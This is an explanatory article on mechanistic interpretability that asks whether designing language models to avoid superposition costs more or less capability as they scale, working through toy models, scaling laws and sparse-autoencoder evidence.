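# Does the capability cost of avoiding superposition grow or shrink as language models get larger?

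## What the cost is and how its growth can be measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Feedforward layers do this by passing what they read through simple units called neurons and writing the result back. The width of the residual stream is how many numbers it holds per token, and the width of a feedforward layer is how many neurons it has. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use the numbers inside a network to work out what it computes. One of the main obstacles is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

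### Six features in three dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "text is in German". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction. They acknowledge that a feature is hard to define exactly, and their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

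A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another. If six features would help a network with its task, it can use three dimensions to represent the three most frequent features without overlap and ignore the rest, or it can represent all six in overlapping directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use the first option to illustrate the absence of superposition in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on six features in three dimensions, the features often formed an octahedron, with one pair at opposite ends of each of three axes.

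Suppose "text is in German" points along (1, 0, 0) and "text is Python code" points along (−1, 0, 0). To read a feature, the network projects the activation vector onto that feature's direction. German prose gives a reading of 1 for German and −1 for Python. The −1 is interference, the error that one feature causes in reading another because their directions are not perpendicular. A ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes it. But the ReLU can't help with a Python file full of German comments, because the two features cancel and both readings are zero.

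How much this matters depends on how often the two features occur together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for one such pair, assuming each feature is present independently with probability p. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an error of p. Storing both at opposite ends of an axis gives 2p², since errors arise only when both are present. For the three pairs of the octahedron, the errors are 3p and 6p². If each feature appears on 1% of inputs, these are 0.03 and 0.0006, a fiftyfold reduction. The two errors become equal when p reaches one half. Many features of language are far rarer than 1%. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since language models have information about several of them even though their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

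The same trade-off appears in the loss of their simplest toy network, which has no activation function. Up to constants, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance to the task. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In this linear network, extra features never repay the interference they cause. Adding a ReLU changes the result, because negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is present. With rare features, superposition then pays. Liu and colleagues likewise found that, among models of equal width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss.

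### What superposition does to interpretation

If the three axes of the octahedron are neurons, each neuron carries two unrelated features, which makes it polysemantic. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with superposition, and Shi and colleagues separate them with an example in which two features are stored at right angles, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and do not interfere. The neurons are then polysemantic without superposition. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, whose individual dimensions have no special role and so do not count as neurons in this sense.

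Someone who sees that a polysemantic neuron is active cannot tell which of its features is present. Weights also become hard to interpret, since a weight makes sense only when it connects things one already understands. Elhage and colleagues consider it a more serious loss that researchers can no longer list all the features. If each neuron represented one feature, they could do so by going through the neurons, and a full list would be a large step towards showing that a model contains no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. In a model with superposition, nobody knows in advance how many features there are to find.

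One response to superposition is to leave the model unchanged and estimate its features afterwards, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct another model's activations as a sparse sum of many candidate features. The alternative is to build a model with less superposition from the start. This usually makes it less capable than a dense model, an ordinary network in which nearly all weights are nonzero and used to process every token. This shortfall is the capability cost. It would grow with model size if large models relied on superposition for more of their ability than small ones do, and shrink if the extra dimensions of a large model let features stop sharing dimensions. The evidence is thin. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, reports that researchers have so far evaluated most of them only at small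 or moderate scale.

### Four ways to state the cost

To state the cost of avoiding superposition, we have to compare models with and without it that have the same amount of some resource. Elhage and colleagues expect a large cost when the number of neurons is fixed, because a network with n neurons and superposition probably performs like a monosemantic one with several times as many. But they add that the real constraint is computation, not the number of neurons, and that the two need not increase together. Parameter counts need similar care, because a model may have many total parameters (all its weights) but few nonzero ones. A mixture of experts splits a layer into many subnetworks, and a router uses only a few of them for each token, so the active parameters (the weights used on a given token) are a small part of the total. Such a model can look inefficient per total parameter but efficient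 per active one.

Once the resource is settled, the most direct measure is the loss gap, which is the loss of the superposition-reducing model minus that of the dense model. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the actual next token, measured in nats. A gap of 0.05 nats means that the superposition-reducing model typically assigns the right token about 5% less probability than the dense model does.

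Equivalent model size expresses the gap in parameters. It is the size of the dense model that reaches the same loss, divided by the model's own size. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a hypothetical example in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper on an activation function meant to reduce superposition. If a dense model with 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.3 and one with 2 billion reaches 2.1, then a 1-billion-parameter model of the new design that reaches 2.1 has an equivalent model size of 2. A design that performs worse than a dense model of the same size has a value below 1.

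A developer may care more about the extra compute for equal loss, which is how many times the dense model's training compute the new design needs to reach the same loss. Measuring this means finding a larger model of the new design that matches a given dense model, whereas equivalent size is found by matching a given model of the new design to a smaller dense one. The two measures are reciprocals only if the equivalent size is the same fraction at every scale.

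The remaining measure is the capability–interpretability frontier, the best interpretability reached at each level of capability within a family of models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) plot this frontier for models trained with most of their weights at zero. They measure capability by pretraining loss. To measure interpretability, they take 20 simple Python code-completion tasks, prune the model for each task to the smallest circuit that still reaches a set loss, and average the number of connections left. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero yields smaller circuits but a higher loss, so models with different numbers of nonzero weights trace out the frontier. Gao and colleagues found that models with more total parameters have a better frontier.

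The cost can grow even as this frontier improves, because every point on the frontier is a sparse model and dense models also improve with size. By the scaling law worked through below, a dense model's loss drops by about 0.61 nats between 100 million and 10 billion parameters. If a sparse family's loss, at equal circuit size, dropped by 0.4 nats over the same range, its frontier would improve but its gap to dense models would widen by about 0.2 nats. Gao and colleagues, who report the better frontier, do not claim that the cost is falling. Their paper also describes weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

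### The same losses as a growing and a shrinking cost

Loss gap and equivalent size can disagree about the direction of the trend, and a published scaling law shows by how much. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred dense transformers. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters that they trained afterwards to test their conclusions, and it reads:

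loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The term with N is the loss added by finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by finite training. If two models train on the same tokens, and the design affects only what the model can do with its parameters, the other terms cancel and the comparison depends only on 406.4 / N^0.34. This quantity, the reducible loss R, is 0.774 nats at 100 million parameters and 0.162 at 10 billion.

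A design that performs like a dense model of k times its size then has a loss gap of

gap = R × (k^−0.34 − 1)

and the same relation turned round gives k = (1 + gap / R)^(−1/0.34). Now take two imaginary designs. One always performs like a dense model 40% smaller, which is within the range that Elhage and colleagues reported for an early form of their activation function. The other always has a loss 0.05 nats above that of a dense model of its own size.

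| Parameters | Reducible loss of a dense model (nats) | Loss gap of the design that acts 40% smaller (nats) | Equivalent size of the design with a 0.05-nat gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.774 | 0.147 | 17% smaller |
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 0.067 | 32% smaller |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.031 | 55% smaller |

The design with a constant handicap in size has a loss gap that shrinks almost fivefold, while the design with a constant loss gap has a handicap that more than triples. In results between these two cases, the loss gap shrinks while the handicap grows, so the cost can be described as either falling or rising. For example, if a design's loss gap were 0.147 nats at 100 million parameters and 0.05 at 10 billion, the gap would have shrunk by two thirds, but the design would have gone from performing like a model 40% smaller to performing like one 55% smaller.

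The constant gap looks even worse when measured in extra compute. Hoffmann and colleagues approximate training compute as 6 × N × D, so compute is proportional to model size if the number of tokens and the work per parameter stay the same. The design that acts 40% smaller needs 1.67 times the dense model's compute at every size. The design with the 0.05-nat gap needs 1.2 times as much to match a dense model of 100 million parameters and 3 times as much at 10 billion. Near 300 billion, the dense model's reducible loss falls to 0.05 nats, so by this arithmetic the design could not catch up at any size without more data. The 300 billion figure is an extrapolation, because the fitted models went up to about 16 billion parameters.

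Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the law's constants from 240 of the original data points, which they reconstructed from a published plot. They found that the original optimizer had stopped too early. Their refit differs significantly in the constant term and the data exponent, but not in the two constants used here, which become 482.01 and 0.3478. With these values, the design that performs like a model 40% smaller has gaps of 0.155 and 0.031 nats at the two ends of the table, and the design with a 0.05-nat gap performs like models 16% and 54% smaller, respectively. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms the law's recommended split of compute between model size and data.

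The conversion between model size and loss depends on constants that vary with the data and architecture. Elhage and colleagues, using scaling laws for their own models, equate a 5% change in size with roughly 0.01 nats in most cases. For the same change, the Chinchilla constants give 0.014 nats at 100 million parameters and 0.003 at 10 billion.

Equivalent size and extra compute are safer measures of how the cost grows than the gap in nats. Dense models' losses flatten out as the models get larger, so the gap in nats can narrow merely because there is less loss left to differ over. However, equivalent size and extra compute are sensitive to noise. An error of 0.01 nats in a measured loss amounts to about 4% of model size at 100 million parameters and 16% at 10 billion, so an apparent trend in equivalent size needs more careful measurement at the large end, where training runs are expensive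 and usually few.

### Holding interpretability fixed

None of these conversions helps if the design removes different proportions of superposition at different model sizes. Elhage and colleagues point out, in the paper on their activation function, that interpretability is trivial to achieve if any loss of capability is acceptable, because one could replace the network with a linear regression. A low capability cost is just as easy to achieve with a design that leaves superposition in place. If a design removes most superposition in a small model and hardly any in a large one, its capability cost may stay flat or fall simply because the design has stopped working. This is a real possibility, since Elhage and colleagues suspect that the normalization step that restored their models' performance also let some superposition back in.

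Establishing the trend therefore requires measuring both capability and interpretability at every model size, so that researchers can compare loss at equal interpretability or interpretability at equal loss. Circuit size and the share of neurons that a person can explain are both proxies for superposition. Shi and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the number of features per dimension that a decoder can recover, but it requires knowing the feature directions, which researchers can only estimate in a trained language model.

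*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measures both the capability cost and its growth, though for adding a concept module to the model rather than for removing superposition itself. It fits scaling laws to loss and four interpretability metrics for two families of language models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of training compute. All four metrics improved with compute, and the module shifted the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount. Even a fixed shift in an exponent makes the capability cost change with compute. If the shift were 0.01 in the unfavourable direction, the interpretable model's reducible loss would rise by 7% relative to the ordinary model's over that thousandfold range, and by another 7% over the next.

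## The theory that giving up superposition costs more as models widen

The main argument that avoiding superposition hurts larger models more comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained toy networks of different widths with and without superposition. The loss fell more slowly with each doubling of width in the networks without superposition. If large language models behave the same way, a model designed to avoid superposition will fall further behind models that use it as both get larger.

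### A toy network with adjustable superposition

The network is a modified version of the one that Elhage and colleagues used for their octahedron. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, and when it is present its strength is a random number between 0 and 2. The network has to squeeze this list into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

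h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ in which the network stores feature i, and b is a list of learned offsets. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, summed over features and averaged over inputs. The width m stands for the width of a language model's residual stream.

Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition without changing the data by adjusting weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight a little at each training step. With positive weight decay, the directions of rare features shrink to almost nothing, because storing those features lowers the loss too little to offset the shrinking. They also used negative weight decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1 and so keeps all the features. After training, most directions had a length near 0 or near 1, so it was easy to count the features that a network represented.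 This number is about m in weak superposition, and far above m and close to n in strong superposition. In the ideal case of weak superposition, there is no superposition at all, because the network gives each of the m most frequent features its own dimension and doesn't represent the rest.

### The loss from features left out

In that ideal case the network makes no error on the m features it represents. Each ignored feature costs its squared strength whenever it is present. The average square of a random number between 0 and 2 is 4/3, so

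loss = 4/3 × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ)

The bracket is the summed frequency of the features left out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) derive a slightly lower exact value in *Emergent phases of superposition*, because the network's best output for each ignored feature is that feature's average value rather than zero. This subtracts pᵢ² from each term, which is negligible for rare features.

How quickly the sum shrinks with width depends on the frequencies. Suppose pᵢ is proportional to i^−α, so that frequency falls as a power of rank, as it does for words. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

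loss ∝ m^−(α−1) − n^−(α−1)

If α exceeds 1 and n is far larger than m, the second term hardly matters and the loss falls as m^−(α−1). This decline is very slow when α is only slightly above 1, because rare features together account for much of the total frequency and each added dimension represents only one more of them. In the nine sets of small toy networks that came closest to having no superposition, the fitted exponents were close to α − 1. When Liu and colleagues used frequencies that fell exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss under weak superposition did not follow a power law.

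### The loss from interference

When a network keeps all n features in m dimensions, its loss comes from overlaps between the features' vectors. Suppose only feature j is present, with strength v. Before the offset and the ReLU, the reading of another feature i is v(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) instead of zero, a squared error of v²(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)². The loss therefore depends on how small the squared overlaps can be.

For directions chosen at random, they average 1/m. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each of its m coordinates has an average square of 1/m, and its overlap with a random direction behaves like one more coordinate. Training can't do much better than chance here. Among n directions of length 1, the largest overlap is always at least

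√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

which is close to 1/√m when n is much larger than m. The network can learn slightly negative offsets that filter out some of the interference, at the price of reading the features that are present a little too low. Liu and colleagues argue that this leaves the scaling unchanged, so the loss falls as 1/m.

This geometry doesn't depend on how often each feature occurs, so the result holds for many kinds of data. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents under strong superposition were 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly.

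At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have the smallest possible overlap, and beyond roughly that number the rarer features crowd together. When feature frequencies fall steeply, with α above 1.5, the measured exponent rises to about 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this rule in experiments but did not derive it. If the rule holds, the exponent with superposition is at least twice the exponent without it for any α above 1.

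### Worked example: α = 1.2

One distribution they tested had α = 1.2. Without superposition, the loss falls with width m as m^−0.2, so doubling the width multiplies the loss by 2^−0.2 = 0.87, a cut of 13%. With superposition, the same doubling cuts the loss by 50%. To match the reduction from each such doubling, the network without superposition has to become 2⁵ = 32 times as wide.

The table starts from a width at which the two losses would be equal, and sets both to 1 there.

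| Width, as a multiple of the start | Loss without superposition | Loss with superposition | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 256 |

The ratio of the loss without superposition to the loss with it grows by 74% with every doubling of width. The difference between the two losses grows until the networks are about 7.5 times their starting width, when the ratio reaches 1/(α − 1), which is 5 here. The difference then shrinks because the superposed network's loss is already close to zero, while the loss of the network without superposition is still slowly falling.

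Equivalent size keeps falling even while the gap narrows. Since the superposed network's loss is inversely proportional to its width, the ratio of the two losses is also how many times narrower a superposed network can be and still match the other. At 1,024 times the starting width, the network without superposition performs like a superposed one 256 times narrower. The difference is larger when measured in parameters, which grow roughly as width to the power 2.52 in the Chinchilla models. At that rate, doubling the width multiplies the parameters by 5.7, and widening 32-fold multiplies them by about 6,200. No developer could build models that much larger, so if the example described language models, designs without superposition would soon become impractical.

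### Exponents in real language models

To test whether language models behave like the superposed toy, Liu and colleagues examined four openly available families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and took its direction from its row in the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. No row had a length near zero, so the models represent all their tokens, in far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line.

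Language models aren't trained on squared error, as the toy model is, so the comparison needs another step. Suppose the final residual stream points exactly along the right token's row. The model still gives some probability to other tokens, depending on how much their rows overlap with that one. If the overlaps are small, the loss can be expanded in powers of them. The positive and negative first-order terms mostly cancel, and the remainder depends more on the data than on the width. The leading term that changes with width is the sum of squared overlaps, which falls as 1/m.

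Liu and colleagues then measured each model's loss on four text collections. They fitted a single power law in width to all the losses, with a separate constant for each pairing of model family and text collection, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they took the exponent of loss against parameters from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit and multiplied it by 2.52 to infer a value of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1.

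All the language models in the sample have superposition, so they provide evidence only about the 1/m law. The slower law for networks without superposition rests on the toy model alone. The fitted exponent also doesn't establish that superposition is the mechanism, because a network without it would also have an exponent of 0.9 if its feature frequencies fell with α = 1.9. Liu and colleagues can set this possibility aside because token frequencies have an α close to 1, but only if tokens are the features that matter. The features that interpretability researchers look for, such as "text is in German", are mostly not single tokens, and nobody has measured how their frequencies fall with rank.

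Shi and colleagues express a similar reservation in their September 2026 survey. They think the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output head but do not identify what makes loss fall throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. Many other theories derive the power law in loss from power laws in the data. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), a position paper defending the superposition account, Liu and Gore suggest that those theories may describe early training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. If the data set the exponent throughout training, giving up superposition would not have to change it.

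### Separating width from depth

Real models get deeper as they get wider, so an exponent fitted to width alone may include the benefit of extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed splitting the loss into a width term and a depth term, but they did not know the form of the depth term. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted the two terms separately to about 200 Chinchilla data points. They obtained exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, with an average error of 0.4% in the predicted loss. They explain the depth term by proposing that the middle layers are similar and each makes a small correction with its own error, so adding layers averages the errors out. Accounting for depth therefore preserves the width result and moves its exponent closer to 1.

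Liu and Gore combine the two laws with a third for training data:

loss = L₀ + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + c_D / D^(1/3)

Here ℓ is the number of layers, L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the c's are constants to be fitted. Results from eight Pythia models are consistent with a version of this formula in which training time replaces data. But the authors consider the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive, since the model sizes cover a narrower range than the Chinchilla data.

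The formula also implies that interference causes only part of a model's loss. When a developer chooses width, depth and data for the lowest loss at a given amount of compute, the data, width and depth terms stand in the ratio 3:2:1, so interference accounts for a third of the reducible loss. If a design without superposition doubled the width term and left the others unchanged, the reducible loss would rise by a third. The loss penalty would grow more slowly than in the toy model at first, and would approach the toy model's growth only once the width term, which falls more slowly, dominated the other two.

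If the total number of parameters is fixed, widening a model to compensate also leaves fewer parameters for depth. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 combinations of depth and width at twelve fixed sizes, up to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Since parameters grow as depth times width squared, the best width grew only as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.27. The models were very small and read text byte by byte, and the result may depend on how they were trained. But it gives some reason to doubt that a developer could get a 32-fold widening by giving up layers.

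### What happens when the features run out

The 32-fold figure assumes that the number of features, n, is practically infinite. In the toy model n is fixed, and the penalty disappears as m approaches n. At m = n every feature can have its own dimension, so both networks reach zero loss. The formulas give the same result, since m^−(α−1) − n^−(α−1) and the minimum overlap are both zero at m = n.

The effect sets in long before that point. With α = 1.2 and the 10,240 features of the larger experiments, the integral formula gives these values for the network without superposition:

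| Width | Share of feature occurrences left out | Widening needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 11-fold |
| 1,024 | 11% | 2.8-fold |
| 10,240 | 0% | none |

So even the narrowest of these networks would need to be 11 times as wide, not 32 times. The required widening is still large, but it shrinks as the network grows, and a wide enough network needs none.

A similar calculation works for tokens, whose α is close to 1. At α = 1 the share left out is ln(n/m) / ln(n), and halving it requires multiplying the width by √(n/m). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, the model would have to be 7 times as wide. If it instead had 10 million features to represent, it would have to be 100 times as wide. Guo and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders and similar methods have extracted millions of feature directions from language models, while Liu and colleagues put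 the width of such models at a few thousand at most. On those numbers, models are far from the width at which features run out, and that width may grow if larger models also represent more features.

How many features are present at once matters as well. Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of toy with equally frequent features and without forcing it to keep them all. Below a critical width, the network left some features out entirely even though it used superposition for the rest, and its loss fell slowly with width. Only above that width did it represent every feature and follow the 1/m law. The critical width grows as

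E × ln(n/E)

up to a constant factor, where E is the average number of features present in an input. For 50 features present out of 10,000, this is about 265.

Above it, their formulas have explicit constants, so the two losses can be compared. In this example, the loss at a width of 1,000 is about 8.8 with superposition and 60 without. At a width of 2,000, it is about 4.4 with superposition and 53 without. The ratio nearly doubles, from 7 to 12, while the gap shrinks slightly, from 51 to 49. The α = 1.2 example shows the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on that choice of frequencies.

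Nobody knows whether language models are narrower or wider than the critical width. If 1,000 out of 10 million features were present at each token, the formula would give a critical width of about 9,000, which is more than the width of most models. Superposition would then bring only part of its benefit, and giving it up would reduce performance less than the 1/m law implies. Sarkar and Deka (2026), whose experiment Guo and colleagues cite, trained narrow models to imitate a language model. They found that when the width was below a threshold of this form, the loss stopped improving at a floor set by discarded features. This is some evidence for the threshold outside toy networks, though the models were deliberately made narrow.

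### A lower exponent or a larger constant

The toy networks also avoid superposition by using weight decay to remove features while the width stays the same, which no proposed design does. Strong weight decay can remove even features for which the network has room. Some of the heavily decayed networks represented fewer than m features, so part of their extra loss came from the weight decay itself. The nine cases behind the fitted exponent of α − 1 largely avoid this problem, because Liu and colleagues chose them for being close to the ideal.

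Practical designs are meant to give features more room. Many act on the neurons of the feedforward layers, as Elhage and colleagues' softmax linear units do, whereas the toy model's width corresponds to the residual stream. Widening a dense layer and its inputs 32-fold multiplies the weights between them by about 1,000, but if most of those weights are zero, or most neurons are inactive on any one token, the computation can grow far less. The theory gives the width that a model without superposition would need, but the resources that width requires depend on the design.

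How the capability penalty changes with width also depends on whether a design discards features or only makes their interference worse. Liu and Gore propose that architectural changes usually affect the constants in their formula but not the exponents, and they expect this of mixtures of experts. Suppose a design keeps every feature but raises c_m by 20%. Its models then need 20% more width at every size to bring the width term back down. Without the extra width, their loss gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

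Liu and Gore attach the condition that the underlying mechanism stays the same, and a design that caps the number of features per dimension violates it. With a cap of ten features per dimension and α = 1.2, the loss from features left out is 37% lower than with one feature per dimension, but it still falls by only 13% each time the width doubles, as long as n is much larger than 10m. So a design that allows substantial superposition can still have a capability cost that rises as the model grows, if the cap stays fixed.

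Liu and colleagues trained their toy models until the loss stopped falling, but developers usually stop training large models earlier. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) analyses how fast a related toy model learns. Without superposition, its learning exponent depends on the statistics of the data, much as the width exponent does, but superposition removes that dependence. A comparison of two real designs after equal training could therefore reflect differences in how fast they learn as well as in what they can represent.

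## Whether larger models hold more features per dimension

The toy networks performed just as well without superposition once they had as many dimensions as features. The performance lost by avoiding superposition would therefore keep growing with model size only if larger models learn new features faster than they gain dimensions.

### Why features have to outgrow width

If a dense model represents F features in a layer of width m, a model with one feature per dimension must be F/m times as wide to represent the same features. Models shaped like the Chinchilla family become about 6 times as wide between 100 million and 10 billion parameters. Suppose the smaller model holds ten features per dimension. If the larger model represents only the same features, it holds 1.6 per dimension, so avoiding superposition requires a layer 1.6 times as wide instead of ten times. If the number of features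 grows in proportion to width, the layer must be ten times as wide at both sizes. The required factor rises with model size only if the number of features grows faster than width.

One reason to expect this is the quantization hypothesis, which says that models learn features in order of how much each one lowers the loss, and that larger models learn more of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain some of its results. If the frequency of features falls with rank to the power α, the loss from unlearned features falls as F^−(α−1), where F is the number of features learned. In the Chinchilla law, the loss due to finite size falls as N^−0.34, where N is the number of parameters. The two agree if F grows as N^(0.34/(α−1)), which is faster than width for any α between 1 and about 1.86. At α = 1.34, the number of features would grow in proportion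 to parameters, a hundredfold over the range above.

But loss can fall without an increase in the number of features. Liu and colleagues' toy networks with strong superposition represented nearly the same features whether they were narrow or wide, and the wider ones had lower loss because interference was weaker. If language models improve in the same way, they hold fewer features per dimension as they grow. The two accounts predict opposite trends, so deciding between them requires measuring features per dimension at different model sizes.

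### Larger models need larger dictionaries

The most direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they took activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. Their autoencoder computes a strength for each of its candidate features, called latents, and rebuilds the activation vector from only the k strongest.

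With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. Larger models having more features could explain both results, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

Larger models might have more features present at once, which 32 active latents cannot capture however many there are to choose from. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives an idea of how much this matters. If Q is the total number of latents, and an error of 1 is what one gets by always guessing the average activation, their constants work out to

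error with 32 active latents = 1.49 / Q^0.163 + 0.20

error with 128 active latents = 2.14 / Q^0.221 + 0.18

At 1 million latents, the errors are 0.36 and 0.28. An autoencoder limited to 32 active latents would need roughly 70 million latents in total to reach an error of 0.28. So if k, the number of active latents, is held fixed, a model with more features active per token could appear to have far more features in total.

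The other explanation is that larger models usually have wider residual streams, so 32 directions span a smaller part of the stream. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width, and that unstructured noise is much harder for an autoencoder to model than features are. A wider stream with more noise could produce both of their results even if it held no additional features.

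The dictionaries also miss some of what the models use. When Gao's team replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Why the number of latents is not the number of features

Even a perfect reconstruction of a model's activations would not show how many features the model has, because an autoencoder can achieve one without finding any structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct every activation exactly by giving each possible activation its own latent.

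Practical autoencoders do something milder, often splitting one feature into several latents. For instance, separate latents for abbreviations and for shouting may replace a single latent for capital letters. Practical autoencoders also contain latents that never fire. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Gao and colleagues give the same number for the latents still active in the 34-million-latent autoencoder from Anthropic's work on that model. A larger or smaller autoencoder would have given a different number, and the Anthropic researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features.

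Continuous features cause a different kind of overcounting. A model might represent the time of day, for example, as a position on a circle in two dimensions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from such a circle. Each latent responded to a short arc, and adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. A researcher who counted latents would therefore count this one feature dozens of times.

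Michaud and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents, Q, among features. They assume that feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−α, and that its error falls as q^−β with q latents assigned to it. In the best division, one more latent brings the same gain for every feature, so the number assigned to feature i is proportional to i^(−α/(1+β)). If β is smaller than α − 1, the most common features take a fixed share of all latents, however large Q is, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as Q^((1+β)/α). With α = 1.5 and β = 0.1, a hundred times as many latents would find about 29 times as many features. In one of their simulations, where only the most common feature was continuous, an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features.

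Nobody knows α or β for real features, so we don't know whether this happens in language models. Michaud and colleagues also found that it didn't happen when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, because the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. If real features vary in strength this way, continuous ones may add little to the count.

These problems would matter less for comparing small and large models if the overcounting were equally bad at every size, but it may not be. A larger model may represent continuous quantities more finely, which would take more latents and inflate its feature count. It may also have more rare features that the autoencoder misses, which would lower the count. The sizes of these two errors are unknown.

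### Single neurons from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that represent known features. They tested more than 100 features, such as "text is in French" and "this token is a verb", in seven models from the Pythia family. For each feature, they trained classifiers that could use at most k neurons in a feedforward layer, lowering k from 256 to 1. When a classifier that uses one neuron does about as well as one that uses hundreds, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for the feature.

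On average, classifiers needed fewer neurons in larger models, most clearly for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. This seems to contradict the idea that larger models hold more features per dimension. But the pattern varied a good deal between features. Results for parts of speech and compound words were much the same at every size, and for some of the simplest properties of text, neurons were more dedicated in the smallest models than in larger ones.

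Gurnee's team attribute part of this to splitting, which Elhage and colleagues described earlier in their softmax linear unit models. A small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A classifier for capitals then needs several neurons in the larger model, even if each one is monosemantic.

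The rise in dedicated neurons is weak evidence against growing superposition, because most of these features are common. Toy models give the most frequent and important features their own dimensions and make the rare ones share. A larger model could therefore dedicate a neuron to French while representing many more rare features in the others. In the Pythia models, the number of neurons rises by a factor of 43, from about 12,000 to 524,000, while the number of parameters rises almost a hundredfold. If the number of features grew in proportion to parameters, the largest model would have more features per neuron and still have plenty of neurons to dedicate to the features on Gurnee's list.

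Compound words are a likely place for such crowding. A model has to treat "social security" differently from its two separate words, and there are far more such combinations than neurons. In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to many unrelated combinations. Three of them added together picked out "social security" almost perfectly. Compound words suit superposition because only one can end at a given token, so their features rarely interfere. Judging from the weights, the first quarter of the layers seemed to use much more superposition than the rest. But the researchers tested only 21 compound words, so a larger model could have learned thousands more without changing their results.

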